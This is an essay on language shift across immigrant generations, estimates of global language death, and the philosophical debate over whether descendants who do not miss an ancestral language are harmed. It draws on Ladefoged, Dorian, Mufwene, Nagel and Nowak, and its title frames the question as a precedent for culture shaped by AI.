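# Language and cultural loss that descendants do not feel, as a precedent for AI-mediated culture

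## How a language disappears over a few generations

Language shift is a community's move from its own language to another, usually over several generations. For example, a woman might speak only the old language. Her son speaks it with her and uses the majority language at work. His daughter understands her grandmother but answers in the majority language. The daughter's child knows a greeting and the names of a few dishes, and may not notice that anything is missing, though the old woman may grieve over the loss.

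An unfelt loss is the absence of something that earlier generations had and valued but later ones do not miss. People have long asked whether losing a language in this way harms anyone. A similar question now arises about the culture that people write, translate and choose with the help of AI systems, since a generation raised with AI might not miss what those systems displaced.

Language death is the end point of shift, when nobody speaks the language any more. Manx, the language of the Isle of Man, lost its last native speaker when Ned Maddrell died in 1974. A dormant language also has no fluent speakers, but some people still regard it as theirs. Some writers prefer the word "sleeping". *What is language loss?* (Haynes, 2010) uses it for languages documented well enough that people could piece them together and speak them again. A heritage language is the language of a person's ancestors,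 whether or not that person speaks it.

Assimilation is broader than any of these: it is the absorption of a group into a larger society until its members no longer live or see themselves as distinct. Language tends to be lost early. According to the Migration Policy Institute's summary, the sociologist Milton Gordon proposed in 1964 that newcomers first take on the culture and language of the host society, and that close social ties and large-scale intermarriage follow. A family can therefore go on calling itself Polish long after it stops speaking Polish.

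### The three-generation pattern

The best figures on how fast families shift from one language to another come from immigrants. Joshua Fishman, a sociologist of language, did much to establish the generational approach. He and Nahirny used a large study of language maintenance in *American Immigrant Groups* to examine how ethnic identification continues across generations. Bohnacker and Haddad (2025) describe the popular version of the generational model in *Arabic as a home language in Sweden*. In this version, the first generation keeps its native language at home and learns the majority language, often imperfectly. The second grows up with both, becomes stronger in the majority language and does not always pass on the other. The third speaks little besides the majority language, though the heritage may still matter to its identity.

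The sociologist Rumbaut (2007), in *The Evolution of Language Competencies, Preferences and Use Among Immigrants*, gave the US House of Representatives figures from a survey of 4,780 adults aged 20 to 40 in greater Los Angeles:

| Respondent | Grew up with a non-English language at home (%) | Speaks it very well (%) | Prefers English at home (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrated at 13 or older | 97.4 | 86.9 | 17.7 |
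| Immigrated before 13 | 92.9 | 46.6 | 60.7 |
| US-born, two immigrant parents | 83.5 | 36.1 | 73.4 |
| US-born, one immigrant parent | 46.5 | 17.3 | 92.5 |
| Three or four immigrant grandparents | 34.3 | 11.9 | 97.0 |
| One or two immigrant grandparents | 18.7 | 3.1 | 98.3 |
| No immigrant grandparents | 10.4 | 2.0 | 99.0 |

The rows do not follow one group through time. The lower ones include many white and Black Americans whose families arrived long ago, and only 67 people had three or four immigrant grandparents. But the decline also appears within a single group. Rumbaut merged this survey with one from San Diego and counted a language as dead in any respondent who could not speak it very well. Among people of Mexican origin, 35 percent of those with one immigrant parent still spoke Spanish very well, compared with 5 percent of those whose parents and grandparents were all born in the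 United States. Using life tables, which demographers use to estimate human lifespans, he put the life expectancy of Mexican Spanish in Southern California at 3.08 generations. When he instead counted the language as alive only in people who preferred to speak it at home, the figure was 1.96. The calculation depends on the children and grandchildren of today's immigrants behaving as earlier ones did, and Rumbaut acknowledges that Spanish-language media or continued immigration could slow the decline.

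Some families lose a language sooner than the usual pattern, and others keep it longer. Alba, Logan and colleagues (2002), in *Only English by the third generation?*, compared 1990 US census data with data on the descendants of European immigrants in 1940 and 1970. They found that Asian families were moving to English at roughly the European pace, and Spanish-speaking families more slowly. The University of Alberta's *Mind the generation gap* describes Canadian research in which the loss came sooner than expected, in the second generation, because parents who worried about their children's English spoke English to them. Macdonald (2026), however, calls the three-generation rule a myth, citing a University of Toronto project that has followed the city's heritage languages for more than 25 years and found them still spoken and largely unchanged from one generation to the next. That project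 was designed to study how the languages change, so it is better evidence about the speech of people who kept a language than about how many kept it.

A language is typically lost when a parent who speaks it raises a child who never fully learns it. Some people do lose a language they once had, but this accounts for much less of the shift. Rumbaut also reports on a study that followed 3,071 children of immigrants from about age 14 to about 24. Over that decade, the share who said they spoke their parents' language very well rose from 33 to 46 percent. Montrul (2024), in *Intergenerational attrition*, notes that young adults whose parents speak the language range from fully fluent speakers to "receptive bilinguals", who understand it without really speaking it, like the granddaughter in the family above.

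This partly explains why each generation takes its own situation as normal. The son remembers a house where everyone spoke the old language. His daughter remembers one where only the old people did, and her child has no such memory. None of them may ever have given up a language they spoke well, so the later generations can't compare the present with a time when they spoke it well themselves.

Children also contribute to the shift. In the study that followed immigrants' children, 96 percent of those born in the United States to two immigrant parents lived at age 14 in homes where the main language was not English, and 81 percent of them already preferred English. Bohnacker and Haddad surveyed the parents of 100 Arabic-speaking children in Sweden. The parents generally considered Arabic and Swedish equally important, but in many homes the children and their siblings brought in more Swedish.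 Other parents have deliberately not passed on their language, and Haynes notes that some of them made this choice after schools had punished them for speaking it.

By the third generation, according to a classic essay that Rumbaut quotes, the grandchildren "become literally outsiders to their ancestral heritage." As outsiders, they are less likely to miss it, but surveys are needed to establish how many descendants feel no loss.

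Immigrant families are an imperfect guide to language death because a language they stop speaking can survive elsewhere. When a family in Los Angeles stops speaking Spanish, people in Mexico still speak it, and a great-grandchild can learn it from them. Haynes distinguishes this loss within a family from the loss of a whole language, which threatens Indigenous communities whose languages have no speakers anywhere else. The pace can also differ. Rumbaut notes that some relatively isolated Indigenous groups, such as the Navajo, have shifted to English much more slowly than immigrants have.

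### The scale of language death

People speak or sign about 7,500 languages today. Half are endangered and roughly four disappear each year, according to Science News' *The golden age of language was a few thousand years ago*. Other accounts give a rate several times higher, at one every few weeks. Speakers are very unevenly spread across languages. Dolan (2026) reports in *Roughly 7,500 languages exist worldwide today, with half now endangered* that nearly 5 billion people use at least one of the ten most common languages.

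Forecasts of language loss differ widely. In 1992, the linguist Michael Krauss predicted that 90 percent of the world's languages would probably be gone within a century. Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) forecast a much smaller loss in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, which analysed 6,511 spoken languages. According to ScienceAlert's *A Forgotten Wave of Extinction May Have Erased Thousands of Human Languages*, they found that without intervention the rate of loss could triple within 40 years, and more than 1,500 languages could be gone by the end of the century. Losing four languages a year would total only about 300 by then, so even this lower forecast implies a sharp acceleration.

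A language can be dying while thousands of people still speak it. *Which American Languages are Dying?*, a demographic paper, treats speakers as a population that grows through births and new learners and shrinks through deaths and people who stop speaking the language. If each generation of speakers has R times as many children as it needs to replace itself, after allowing for early deaths, then 1/R of those children must learn the language to keep the number of speakers steady. That share is half the children in a community that doubles every generation and all of them in a community that only replaces itself.

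The paper applies this kind of reasoning to the seven largest Indigenous language communities in the United States, using census survey data from 2013 to 2017. The average age of speakers ranged from 38 for Central Yupik to 45 for Cherokee. Even if gains and losses of Western Apache speakers had balanced immediately, the number of speakers would still have settled at about 68 percent of its level at the time, because too few of them were young.

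### The languages nobody remembers

Present language losses may be small compared with past ones. In July 2026 *Science* published a study by Damián Blasi, Claire Bowern and two colleagues, who estimated how many languages existed at each point in the last 12,000 years. Writing is only about 6,000 years old and early records are patchy, so they had to make these estimates indirectly.

The Max Planck Society's *The lost golden age of language diversity* (2026) reports a central estimate of 4,500 to 6,200 languages 12,000 years ago, probably fewer than today, with a wider plausible range of 3,300 to 7,800. The researchers started with 171 societies of hunter-gatherers and fishers whose way of life had not been transformed by contact with farmers. According to Dolan, the median group in such societies has about 800 people, because walking distances and food needs limit how large a cohesive group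 can grow. The researchers assumed that groups 12,000 years ago were of similar size and that each spoke its own language, then combined this with estimates of the world population at that time, which run from 4.4 to 7 million.

To connect that starting point to the present, the team simulated thousands of paths that the average number of people per language could have taken, and combined them with independent estimates of population growth. The number of languages equals the population divided by that average. In Bowern's round figures, there were 5,000 languages for 6 million people at the start and there are 7,500 for 8 billion now, or about 1,200 people per language then and more than a million now. The number of languages rises as long as population grows proportionally faster than the number of people per language, and falls when states and empires bring ever more people into one language.

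In most of the paths, the number of languages rises for thousands of years, peaks between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago and then drops steeply. Science News puts the peak at 20,000 to 75,000 languages, while KSL's *Study documents a precipitous decline in the number of languages*, a Reuters story, puts it at 30,000 to more than 75,000. If this is right, the decline began well before European colonial expansion, and for a time it was faster than in pessimistic forecasts for the year 2100.

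The peak is uncertain because it is an inference from two endpoints and a population curve, and nobody has counted the languages in between. Bowern told ScienceAlert that the models include no local factors, such as the different dates at which farming reached different regions or the replacement of whole populations. They also cannot identify which empires caused the losses. Lyle Campbell, a linguist who was not involved, says in Scientific American's *Humanity’s ‘golden age’ of language may have occurred 2,000 years ago* that the work may be on the right track but is "highly speculative". Johanna Nichols, another outside linguist, doubts that neighboring languages were distinct. Many small communities may have spoken a continuum of overlapping dialects. If so, some of the vanished "languages" differed little from the ones that replaced them.

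Some languages disappeared in ways other than shift. Bowern points out that some ended because other people killed the speakers. Latin turned into French, Italian and Spanish among people who never stopped speaking it.

Even the low figure of 20,000 leaves more than 12,000 languages to account for. Etruscan and Hittite have names and inscriptions, but most of the others left nothing, because the surviving records come mainly from the expanding societies whose languages replaced them. Many people alive today presumably descend from speakers of those lost languages but can't know which ones, so most dead languages have no identifiable descendants to mourn them.

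### Who is worse off?

Everyone who felt the loss of those languages is now dead, so it is unclear whom the loss harmed, if anyone.

The loss is hard to assess partly because there is more than one way to judge how well a life goes. One is by how it feels to the person living it, in enjoyment and suffering. By that standard, a missing language matters only if it affects the person's experience, which it can do even if the person never traces the effect to the language. For example, a child who cannot talk with her great-grandmother may have a lonelier childhood, and a child with perfect command of the majority language may have an easier time at school. The other way is to judge a life by what it contains, such as knowledge, friendships, achievements, or a place in a tradition. By that standard, one life could be poorer than another that feels equally good.

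The most common account of harm is the comparative account, on which an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. They need not have been better off before the event. A child who has drunk water from lead pipes since birth was never healthier than she is now, but the pipes harmed her if she would have been healthier without them. Similarly, the great-grandchild may have been harmed by the loss of the old language despite never having spoken it.

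Applying the account requires deciding what the great-grandchild's life would have been like if the family had not shifted languages. She might, for example, have grown up with both languages, or with only the old one and a narrower choice of work. A 1973 survey of Mexican-origin couples in Los Angeles, which Rumbaut describes, suggests how much the difference matters. Keeping Spanish seemed to give immigrants some advantage at work but gave their descendants none, and the descendants who spoke only Spanish tended to be poor and to have had little schooling.

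## The view that nobody is harmed when a language is given up

One view is that giving up a language harms nobody, at least if its speakers did so willingly. The parents did what seemed best, the children grew up with a language that served them better, and the great-grandchildren miss nothing. The best-known source for this view is a linguist who spent much of his career recording rare languages.

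### Ladefoged and the campaigners

In 1992 the journal *Language* published a group of essays urging linguists to act on endangered languages, including the one in which Krauss forecast that most of the world's languages would disappear. Peter Ladefoged, a phonetician at the University of California, Los Angeles, replied later that year in *Another view of endangered languages* (Ladefoged 1992). He praised the campaigners' work but argued that their views would be out of place in some of the African countries where he had worked. Tanzania, for example, was striving for unity, and saw Swahili as a major way to achieve it and tribalism as a threat. He thought it would be irresponsible for a linguist to do anything that might seem to help preserve tribalism.

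Ladefoged also described the Toda, a community of about a thousand people in the Nilgiri Hills of southern India. Many younger Toda wanted to honor their ancestors but also to be part of modern India, and they accepted that this meant no longer using Toda in daily life. Ladefoged thought they were entitled to that view. In Kenya, he worked on Dahalo, which had a few hundred speakers, and asked one of them whether his teenage sons spoke it. The man smiled as he answered that they could understand it but spoke only Swahili. He was proud that his sons had been to school and knew things he did not. Ladefoged asked who he was to say that the man was wrong.

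A phonetician had reason to want Dahalo and Toda to survive. According to a research abstract in *ASA 127th Meeting M.I.T. 1994 June 6-10* (1994), Dahalo's clicks are always nasalized, Toda has three different trills made with the front of the tongue, and without such languages researchers might assume that familiar languages show every sound human speech can use. But a father deciding what his sons should speak has no duty to supply that evidence. Salikoko Mufwene, a linguist at the University of Chicago, made the point more sharply in a mailing-list post in 2000, wondering whether linguists could really think of speakers as human beings who need to survive, rather than as sources of information.

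### The argument in four premises

Ladefoged's own conclusion was about how linguists should behave: they should not assume that they know what is best for the people whose languages they study. That leaves open whether the shift harmed anyone, since people are entitled to make some choices that harm them. The stronger conclusion, that nobody is harmed, needs an argument like this:

1. The parents chose the change.
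2. Their children have a full language and wider prospects.
3. Nobody alive is frustrated or deprived by their own lights, that is, in their own judgment.
4. Harm requires a victim.

On this view, if all four premises are true, the loss harmed nobody. Ladefoged claims that parents chose, and the Dahalo father's pride in his sons' schooling also illustrates the claim about their prospects. Other writers have supported each premise more fully.

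### What the parents chose

The writer Kenan Malik (2011), in *romancing the tongue*, defends the claim about choice in general terms, arguing that most languages die because their speakers want a better life. He treats the suppression of a language, such as Turkey's ban on Kurdish, as a separate matter of political oppression. Hardly anyone in this debate defends such bans, so his argument is best read as covering only languages that people gave up without a ban.

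In *Language Endangerment*, Mufwene describes giving up a language as an adaptation to changing economic and political conditions: people use the language that helps them get by and gradually stop using one that does not. He complains that linguists have counted what speakers lost and paid little attention to what they gained or hoped to gain. He also rejects the common explanation that speakers give up a language because others look down on it and they lose their pride in it.

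Mufwene's evidence includes a comparison of two coastal communities in the United States. Black residents of the South Carolina and Georgia coast speak Gullah, and white residents of Ocracoke Island in North Carolina speak a dialect called the Ocracoke Brogue. Outsiders look down on both, and wealthier newcomers moved into both areas. On Ocracoke the newcomers mixed with the islanders and some intermarried, and the Brogue is now endangered. On the Gullah coast the newcomers and the Gullah speakers lived apart, and Gullah has survived much better. Since both had low prestige, Mufwene concludes that social integration explains the difference.

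Two communities are a small sample, but Mufwene (1998) finds a similar pattern on a much larger scale in *The Ecology of Language*. He observes that European colonizers held local languages in contempt everywhere, yet their languages endangered local ones mainly in colonies where Europeans settled in large numbers and drew the local population into their economy. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, most people can still earn a living in an African language. The languages that displace smaller ones there tend to be widely shared African languages such as Swahili, as happened in the Dahalo family.

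On Mufwene's account, language shift is usually a sensible response to circumstances, but typically not a conscious decision. People decide which language to use on each occasion without seeing where this will lead, and regret it when they notice that the language is dying. He compares them to poor people who leave their families to find work, hoping to return, and often never do. The claim that parents chose the change is therefore true of the Dahalo father only if he saw where his sons' schooling would lead. Many other parents made only the small choices that together produced the change. Even those choices may not have been entirely free, since Mufwene also writes that Native Americans came to need English for their survival.

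Even if the parents did choose freely and with foresight, the choice could still have harmed them, just as a smoker who knows the risks can still get lung cancer. The old legal principle that a willing person suffers no injury is plausible if "injury" means a wrong that someone can complain of, but harm does not require a wrong. The parents' consent is better understood as evidence that they were not harmed, because adults often know their own interests well. It is weaker evidence about their children, who did not consent. For the children, the argument depends on what they received in place of the old language.

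### What the children received

A child who grows up speaking only Swahili has a complete language, in which she can argue, joke, pray and do arithmetic. She might still lack something if each language gave its speakers a distinctive way of thinking. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviews that idea in *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them* (2026). Experiments have found that language does affect thought, but mostly in small ways. In one, people saw a blue square and had to pick which of two others matched it exactly. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers were on average 124 milliseconds faster when one of the two was light blue and the other dark blue. English speakers showed no such effect. Davis doubts that differences of this size can justify the work of keeping a language alive, though he thinks the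 broader question of whether languages carry different world views may never be settled.

The Columbia University linguist John McWhorter also thinks people exaggerate how much of a culture is contained in its language. He wrote about Eyak, an Alaskan language whose last native speaker, Marie Smith Jones, died in 2008. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Don't Cry for Eyak*, he argues that languages grow apart largely through chance changes in sound. The Latin name for August became *agosto* in Spain and *août* in France, and nothing in Spanish or French culture explains the difference. His argument is more convincing for sounds than for vocabulary. Davis cites a report that the Hanunóo, farmers on the Philippine island of Mindoro, have forty expressions for types of soil, and a farmer without those expressions may have to learn the same distinctions some other way.

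The philosopher Nikhil Krishnan adds that some of what a language preserves is not worth keeping. His essay "Sometimes It's O.K. to Let a Language Die" appeared in *The New Yorker* in July 2026 as a review of Sophia Smith Galer's book *How to Kill a Language*. In passages that Davis quotes, Krishnan points out that the everyday category of "fish" once included whales and that the scientific category of mammals improved on it. He also notes that pronouns can reflect a hierarchy between men and women, and honorifics can perpetuate caste distinctions. A child who grows up without such a language may lose some bad ideas along with the good ones, though she may pick up different bad ideas from the new language.

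Krishnan's main example for the claim about wider prospects is France, where much of the rural population spoke Breton, Basque, Occitan or other regional languages well into the nineteenth century. Republicans promoted French in schools so that citizens could understand one another, and in time a farmer from Brittany and a lawyer from Provence could read the same newspaper and serve on the same jury. Krishnan thinks this was "something of real value", but acknowledges the violence and humiliation involved. The French case therefore supports the claim that the children gained, but counts against the claim that their parents chose the change. The argument needs both claims to hold for the same family, as they may for the Dahalo father and his sons.

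The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a more general reason to think that the children lack nothing essential. His essay *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992) responds to arguments such as Will Kymlicka's that people need secure access to their own culture to make meaningful choices. Waldron agrees that people need cultural materials, since a person can't choose to become a priest or a doctor without stories and practices that give those roles meaning. But he denies that the materials must all come from one culture, or from the culture of one's ancestors. He describes someone who lives in San Francisco, learns Spanish, eats Chinese food, listens to Verdi and practices Buddhist meditation. Such a person has plenty of culture, and Waldron thinks most people in modern societies live somewhat like this.

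On Waldron's account, the great-grandchild in a family that has shifted to the majority language still has a culture. She has the majority's stories, some dishes and customs from her own family, and whatever else she picks up. His argument applies less directly to language than to food or music, since nobody can live using fragments of ten languages, but she needs only one complete language and she has it. The shift would be a problem for her only if the majority excluded her from its culture, for instance because of her race. She would then have given up one community without gaining full entry to another.

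The argument that the children benefit is weakest in comparing only one language with the other. Swahili may well have offered the Dahalo sons more than Dahalo alone would have, but they might have grown up with both. David Crystal, a linguist whom Davis quotes at length, recommends that minority children learn the dominant language as well as their own. If a child could have had both without giving up much, her parents' decision may have left her worse off than she could have been, even though it left her better off than they were.

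One reply is that a second language takes time and effort. Davis notes that time spent studying a heritage language can't be spent on something else, and that although bilingualism seems to have cognitive benefits, they come from any second language and perhaps also from music or sport. Mufwene suggests that keeping up two languages is especially burdensome where most other people speak only one. The other reply starts from Mufwene's comparison of Gullah and Ocracoke. If a minority's language tends to survive when the minority stays apart, then the realistic alternative to shift may often have been exclusion from the wider society, which few parents would want for a child. McWhorter goes further, claiming that Indigenous languages survive only where their speakers are isolated and have poor access to modern medicine.

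McWhorter's claim is too strong. The Kota, who live in the Nilgiri Hills like the Toda, are all fluent in Tamil and have kept Kota as the language of their community. Mufwene himself describes African city dwellers who use a European language at work, a regional language in the street and often an ancestral one at home. So whether a child could realistically have had both languages depends on where she lived. The claim that language shift left her no worse off is harder to defend where her neighbors managed with two languages than where a second would have been a great burden.

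### Contented descendants and the need for a victim

Davis is himself a descendant who does not feel the loss. Six of his eight great-grandparents were native speakers of Yiddish, and most of his ancestors had probably spoken it for several hundred years. He never learned it and does not regret that nobody taught him. He also guesses that very few of his ancestors would have been disappointed. His case is a clear example of what the argument requires, but it is not typical, because at school he learned Hebrew, which his ancestors valued more highly than Yiddish, and he still enjoys knowing it. Hebrew gives him another tie to their tradition, which many descendants of communities that changed languages do not have. He still finds the disappearance of other languages very sad and supports communities that want to keep theirs.

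McWhorter observes that Native American groups would object to being told they are no longer Indian because they no longer speak their ancestral languages. This is good evidence that a people can keep its identity after losing its language. It is weak evidence that its members do not miss the language, because someone who insists that she is Eyak may well wish she could speak Eyak.

The claim that nobody alive is deprived also depends on when it is made. It was false of Eyak while Marie Smith Jones was alive, because she minded the loss. Malik, writing in Prospect before her death, conceded that the end of Eyak might be tragic for her. He denied only that anyone had violated her rights, since the language was dying because nobody else wanted to speak it or could. The lack of other speakers doesn't explain why nobody else had learned it. At most, the argument shows that no victim remains once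 the last people who grieved have died, and even that assumes that nothing can harm the dead.

Malik gives the most direct support for the premise that harm requires a victim. He writes that no culture, way of life or language has a "God-given" right to exist. A language has no experiences or interests of its own, so nothing can go badly for the language itself, even if people speak of killing it. Philosophers call the broader idea, that anything bad must be bad for someone, a person-affecting view. The argument needs only the weaker claim that harm is always harm to somebody, which is nearly true by definition. Someone can accept that claim and still think the world is poorer without Eyak, because a loss may be bad without harming anyone. McWhorter himself grants that a language's death is an aesthetic loss, though he thinks it matters to relatively few people.

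Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The great-grandchild could be content, with better prospects than her great-grandmother had, and still be a victim if people can be deprived of something without judging that they are. The child who drank from lead pipes all her life might be content too. To rule this out, the argument also needs the assumption that someone who has good prospects and does not feel or judge herself deprived is not deprived. This assumption is easy to overlook because the words "by their own lights" seem to cover it, but they only describe her judgment, which could be wrong.

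The assumption has some appeal. It stops outsiders from telling contented people that their lives are lacking, which is close to what Ladefoged objected to. It also explains why few people think modern English speakers are victims of the loss of Old English. But it is most appealing when people know what they are missing. Davis knows roughly what Yiddish is and has decided he can do without it, whereas someone who has never heard of her ancestors' language has made no such judgment.

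### Dorian's reply

Nancy Dorian, a linguist at Bryn Mawr College, answered Ladefoged in *Language* in 1993. Turin and Kruijt (2017) count the exchange among the events that made language endangerment a subject of sustained academic study. Dorian had spent decades documenting the Gaelic of fishing communities in East Sutherland, in the Scottish Highlands. According to Bryn Mawr, the Linguistic Society of America awarded her a prize in 2012 for outstanding work on an endangered language.

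She objected first to the idea that a linguist can stay out of politics by leaving a community's decision alone. She argued that anything a linguist does about a threatened language has political meaning, even recording it for posterity. In Ladefoged's Tanzanian example, a linguist who holds back because the government favors Swahili has in effect supported the government's policy. The objection weakens Ladefoged's advice to linguists, but it does not show that the Dahalo speaker's sons were harmed.

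Her point about later generations bears more directly on harm. The father spoke for himself, when his sons' schooling was a recent achievement and he still knew Dahalo. Descendants who grow up with the benefits of the new language may take them for granted and regret that nobody taught them the old one. If so, a linguist who visits during the shift and finds everyone content has asked too early. Crystal raises a related concern in a passage that Davis quotes, saying that communities should consider the effect on their descendants, "who will not be in any position to choose." Children who are taught the old language can stop using it as adults, but if they never learn it, they may find as adults that no speakers are left to learn from.

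A defender of the argument can answer that regret alone does not prove harm. Many adults regret that their parents did not make them practice the piano, but would not exchange their childhood for one with more practice. A grandchild of the Dahalo speaker might wish she knew Dahalo and still think her grandfather made the right choice. Resentment is harder to dismiss, because it includes the judgment that the choice was wrong. If she resents it, someone alive does feel deprived, and the argument fails for her family.

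Outsiders should also be careful about calling the parents' choice free. A visitor who sees a proud father may not see which jobs were closed to Dahalo speakers, or how teachers treated children who spoke the language. Mufwene reports that Dorian's own work in Sutherland led her to conclude that the fishermen gave up Gaelic for English because of economic pressure rather than lost pride. That agrees with his view that shift is an adaptation. The fishermen's decision was practical, but they made it under conditions they had not chosen. Although Mufwene explains why shift is reasonable, he does not conclude that it has no victims. In 1998 he asked why efforts to save languages act on "the victims rather than on the victimizers" and the conditions the latter created.

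### Which premises are factual

Whether the parents chose the change is mostly a factual question that researchers can investigate family by family, though they must also decide how much pressure someone can be under and still be said to choose. Whether the children have a full language and wider prospects is also factual, once researchers specify whether they are comparing the children's lives with a life in the old language alone or in both languages. Surveys and interviews can show whether anyone alive feels frustrated or deprived, and the answer can change from one generation to the next.

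The argument depends on the premise that harm requires a victim and on the unstated assumption that people who do not think themselves deprived are not deprived. Both are claims about what harm is, so no survey can test them. Even if every living descendant of the Dahalo speaker said that they missed nothing, whether they were right would still be an open question.

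## The view that descendants are harmed without knowing it

A rival view is that language shift can harm the great-grandchild even though she is content. Its defenders have to reject the assumption that people are deprived only if they feel or judge themselves deprived. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a well-known argument against that assumption in an essay about death.

### Harm without suffering

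Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues that a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back suffers a misfortune even if he never finds out. This contradicts the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. Nagel thinks people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because betrayal is bad for them, and it was already bad before they discovered it.

Nagel's central example is an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his few remaining desires. Most people would consider this a severe misfortune, above all for the man himself. Yet he does not mind, and nobody pitied him when he was in much the same condition at three months old. Nagel argues that a person's good or bad fortune depends on his history and possibilities as well as on how he feels at the moment. This man was once an intelligent adult and, without the injury,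 would still be one.

The great-grandchild's case is different because she never had the language. But people do not seem to need to lose something to be harmed. Nagel also mentions a man who wastes his life cheerfully trying to communicate with asparagus plants. He may never have had anything better, but he could have, and his life seems poorer than he thinks it is.

Missing out on something is not always a harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the comparative account is open to objections, at least in its simplest form. Suppose the great-grandchild's parents once turned down jobs in Helsinki, where she would have grown up speaking Finnish. Finnish is good to know, but few people would say that her parents harmed her by staying at home. If not knowing her ancestors' language harms her and not knowing Finnish does not, something must explain the difference. Her ancestry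 explains why she might have learned the old language, but not how knowing it would have benefited her.

Nagel also doubts that every missed possibility is a misfortune. He writes that blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and would not be one for a human being if all humans were naturally blind. He doesn't settle how realistic a possibility must be before missing it counts as a misfortune. A child whose grandmother speaks the old language at home came close to learning it, while one whose community stopped speaking it 300 years ago may have been almost as far from learning it as a mole is from seeing.

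Anyone who thinks the language shift harmed the great-grandchild needs to identify a good that her own language does not give her and show that she had a real chance of having it.

### Actions that need a particular language

Ethan Nowak, a philosopher at Umeå University in Sweden, has proposed such a good. He argues that people can do some things only by speaking a particular language. The good he has in mind is not a special way of thinking, and in a short version of his argument for The Philosophers' Magazine, he accepts that any language can express the same propositions, with small exceptions.

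*Language Loss and Illocutionary Silencing* (Nowak 2019) starts from speech acts, things people do by speaking, such as promising, refusing or ordering. Philosophers usually classify them by their content and their force. "You are leaving", "Are you leaving?" and "Leave!" have the same content but differ in force, because the speaker is making a statement, asking a question or giving an order. Nowak thinks this classification is too coarse for some purposes. Fluent listeners also notice how a speaker performs the act, and the manner can be part of what she is doing.

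One of his examples is a love letter in *Eugene Onegin*, Alexander Pushkin's novel in verse. Tatiana begins by addressing Onegin with the formal Russian word for "you". At line 34 she slips into the familiar word, and she returns to the formal one only as she closes the letter. Russian readers see her rush from formality into intimacy. Two English translators, Vladimir Nabokov and James Falen, mark the change with a single "thine" and then return to "you", because most modern English has no everyday familiar form of "you". A footnote can explain the change, but it doesn't have the same effect on the reader.

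A French translator can reproduce the slip by moving from *vous* to *tu*, so this device is not unique to Russian. Nowak's claim is more plausible for acts that depend on several features at once, such as a word's sound, meaning, rarity and past use. A London advertisement for a chicken sandwich used a pun on "fillet" and "fill it". The pun needs two expressions that have those meanings and also sound alike, and it fails even in American English, where "fillet" rhymes with "ballet". On the theory Nowak adopts, a slur is offensive partly because of who has used it and what they did to the people it names. A neutral name for the same people does not call up that history. Nowak uses slurs to show how a word's past affects what a speaker can do with it, not to suggest that they are worth keeping.

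Nowak rejects the objection that these are differences in the effects of speech and that the act itself is the same in any language. Readers can love or hate a pun, Nowak argues, but all fluent readers recognize that the writer is making one. Recognizing what a speaker intends is a hallmark of a speech act, whereas liking the pun or being moved by it is an effect.

The philosophers Rae Langton and Jennifer Hornsby argued that if a man does not recognize a woman's "no" as a refusal, she has lost the ability to refuse him, although she can still say the word. Philosophers call this illocutionary silencing, because an illocutionary act is one performed in saying something, such as refusing. How much recognition a speech act requires is disputed, since a person can lie without anyone noticing. Nowak therefore assumes only that it must be possible for the audience to recognize the act.

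When nobody else understands a language, nobody can recognize what its last speaker is saying in it. Amadeo García García is the last surviving speaker of Taushiro, a language of the Peruvian Amazon. A last speaker who knows another language can still make promises, grant permission and assert things, but not in the ways that only his first language allowed. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Nowak compares people in this position to musicians playing rich and complex music on an instrument that nobody else can hear.

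Some silencing is harmless, as when a child says "You are under arrest" but cannot arrest anyone. Nowak thinks the silencing of a last speaker is serious for two reasons. First, people have a basic interest in belonging to a community whose members can understand one another in full detail, because others know us largely through the words we choose. Second, the silencing is permanent, affects people because of a native language they did not choose, and usually results from unjust conditions. He regards it as a separate harm from the poverty or discrimination that often accompanies it.

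### Descendants with another native language

García has nobody to talk to in Taushiro, but the great-grandchild may have millions of people to talk to in the majority language, which is as much her own as Taushiro is his. She never tries to joke or plead in the old language, so no attempt of hers fails for lack of a listener. Nowak describes the interest at stake as having "at least some community" in which a person is free of the discomfort of speaking a foreign language, and the great-grandchild has such a community.

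Nowak's other comparisons support the same conclusion. In one, from *Multiculturalism, Autonomy, and Language Preservation*, everyone is born with the gifts of a piano prodigy and grows up among pianists, until someone takes your piano away and hands you a tin whistle. That describes a last speaker well, but the great-grandchild grew up with a piano of her own. A referee had objected that nobody has a right to express herself with the utmost subtlety, just as nobody has a right to caviar. Nowak replied that this subtlety is more like brown rice, since nearly everyone acquires it by growing up with a native language. The great-grandchild also acquired it, through the language she grew up with.

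A referee also raised the problem of later generations. Suppose a government moved Quebec from French to English so carefully that every child had a native language and a community in which to use it. Nobody could then complain of being in García's position. Nowak answers that even if this is right, his argument still gives present speakers a claim. He also doubts that the change could be so painless. Children who grow up speaking French with their parents will be able to do things in French that they cannot do in English, so they will need other French speakers. Parents and children also each have an interest in sharing a native language with the other. He expects these interests to arise in every generation.

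This is a good reply in the case of the granddaughter who understands the old language but answers in the majority one. She misses some of what her grandmother does with words and cannot do the same in return. But the interests stop arising once parents and children share the majority language as their native language. Both then have what Nowak says they need, and his argument gives them no reason to want the old language back. The argument therefore applies to the last speakers and to children who grow up among them without fully learning the language, but not to a great-grandchild whose parents never spoke it. Nowak allows that in many cases of migration the failure to pass on a language may be acceptable on balance.

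His argument also implies that if harm to individual speakers were the only problem, it might be best to help communities change languages faster, so that fewer people ended up in García's position. Few campaigners for endangered languages would welcome that conclusion. Nowak credits the point to the philosopher Véronique Munoz-Dardé and the editors of *Mind*, the journal that published the paper. He takes it as a sign that the problem with language loss goes beyond harm to individual speakers.

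### Søgaard's objections and Chaucer's English

Anders Søgaard, in *What is lost when a language dies?* (2024), doubts that language loss silences even the last speakers in this sense. He argues that Nowak assumes, without empirical support, that people need both cultural knowledge and language for what they do to have illocutionary force. A tourist who knows nothing of local customs can still ask for bread, and someone who speaks no word of the language can refuse a second helping by putting a hand over the plate. Søgaard concludes that speakers keep their illocutionary force when their language dies, although he considers the death a significant loss, comparable to the loss of a species.

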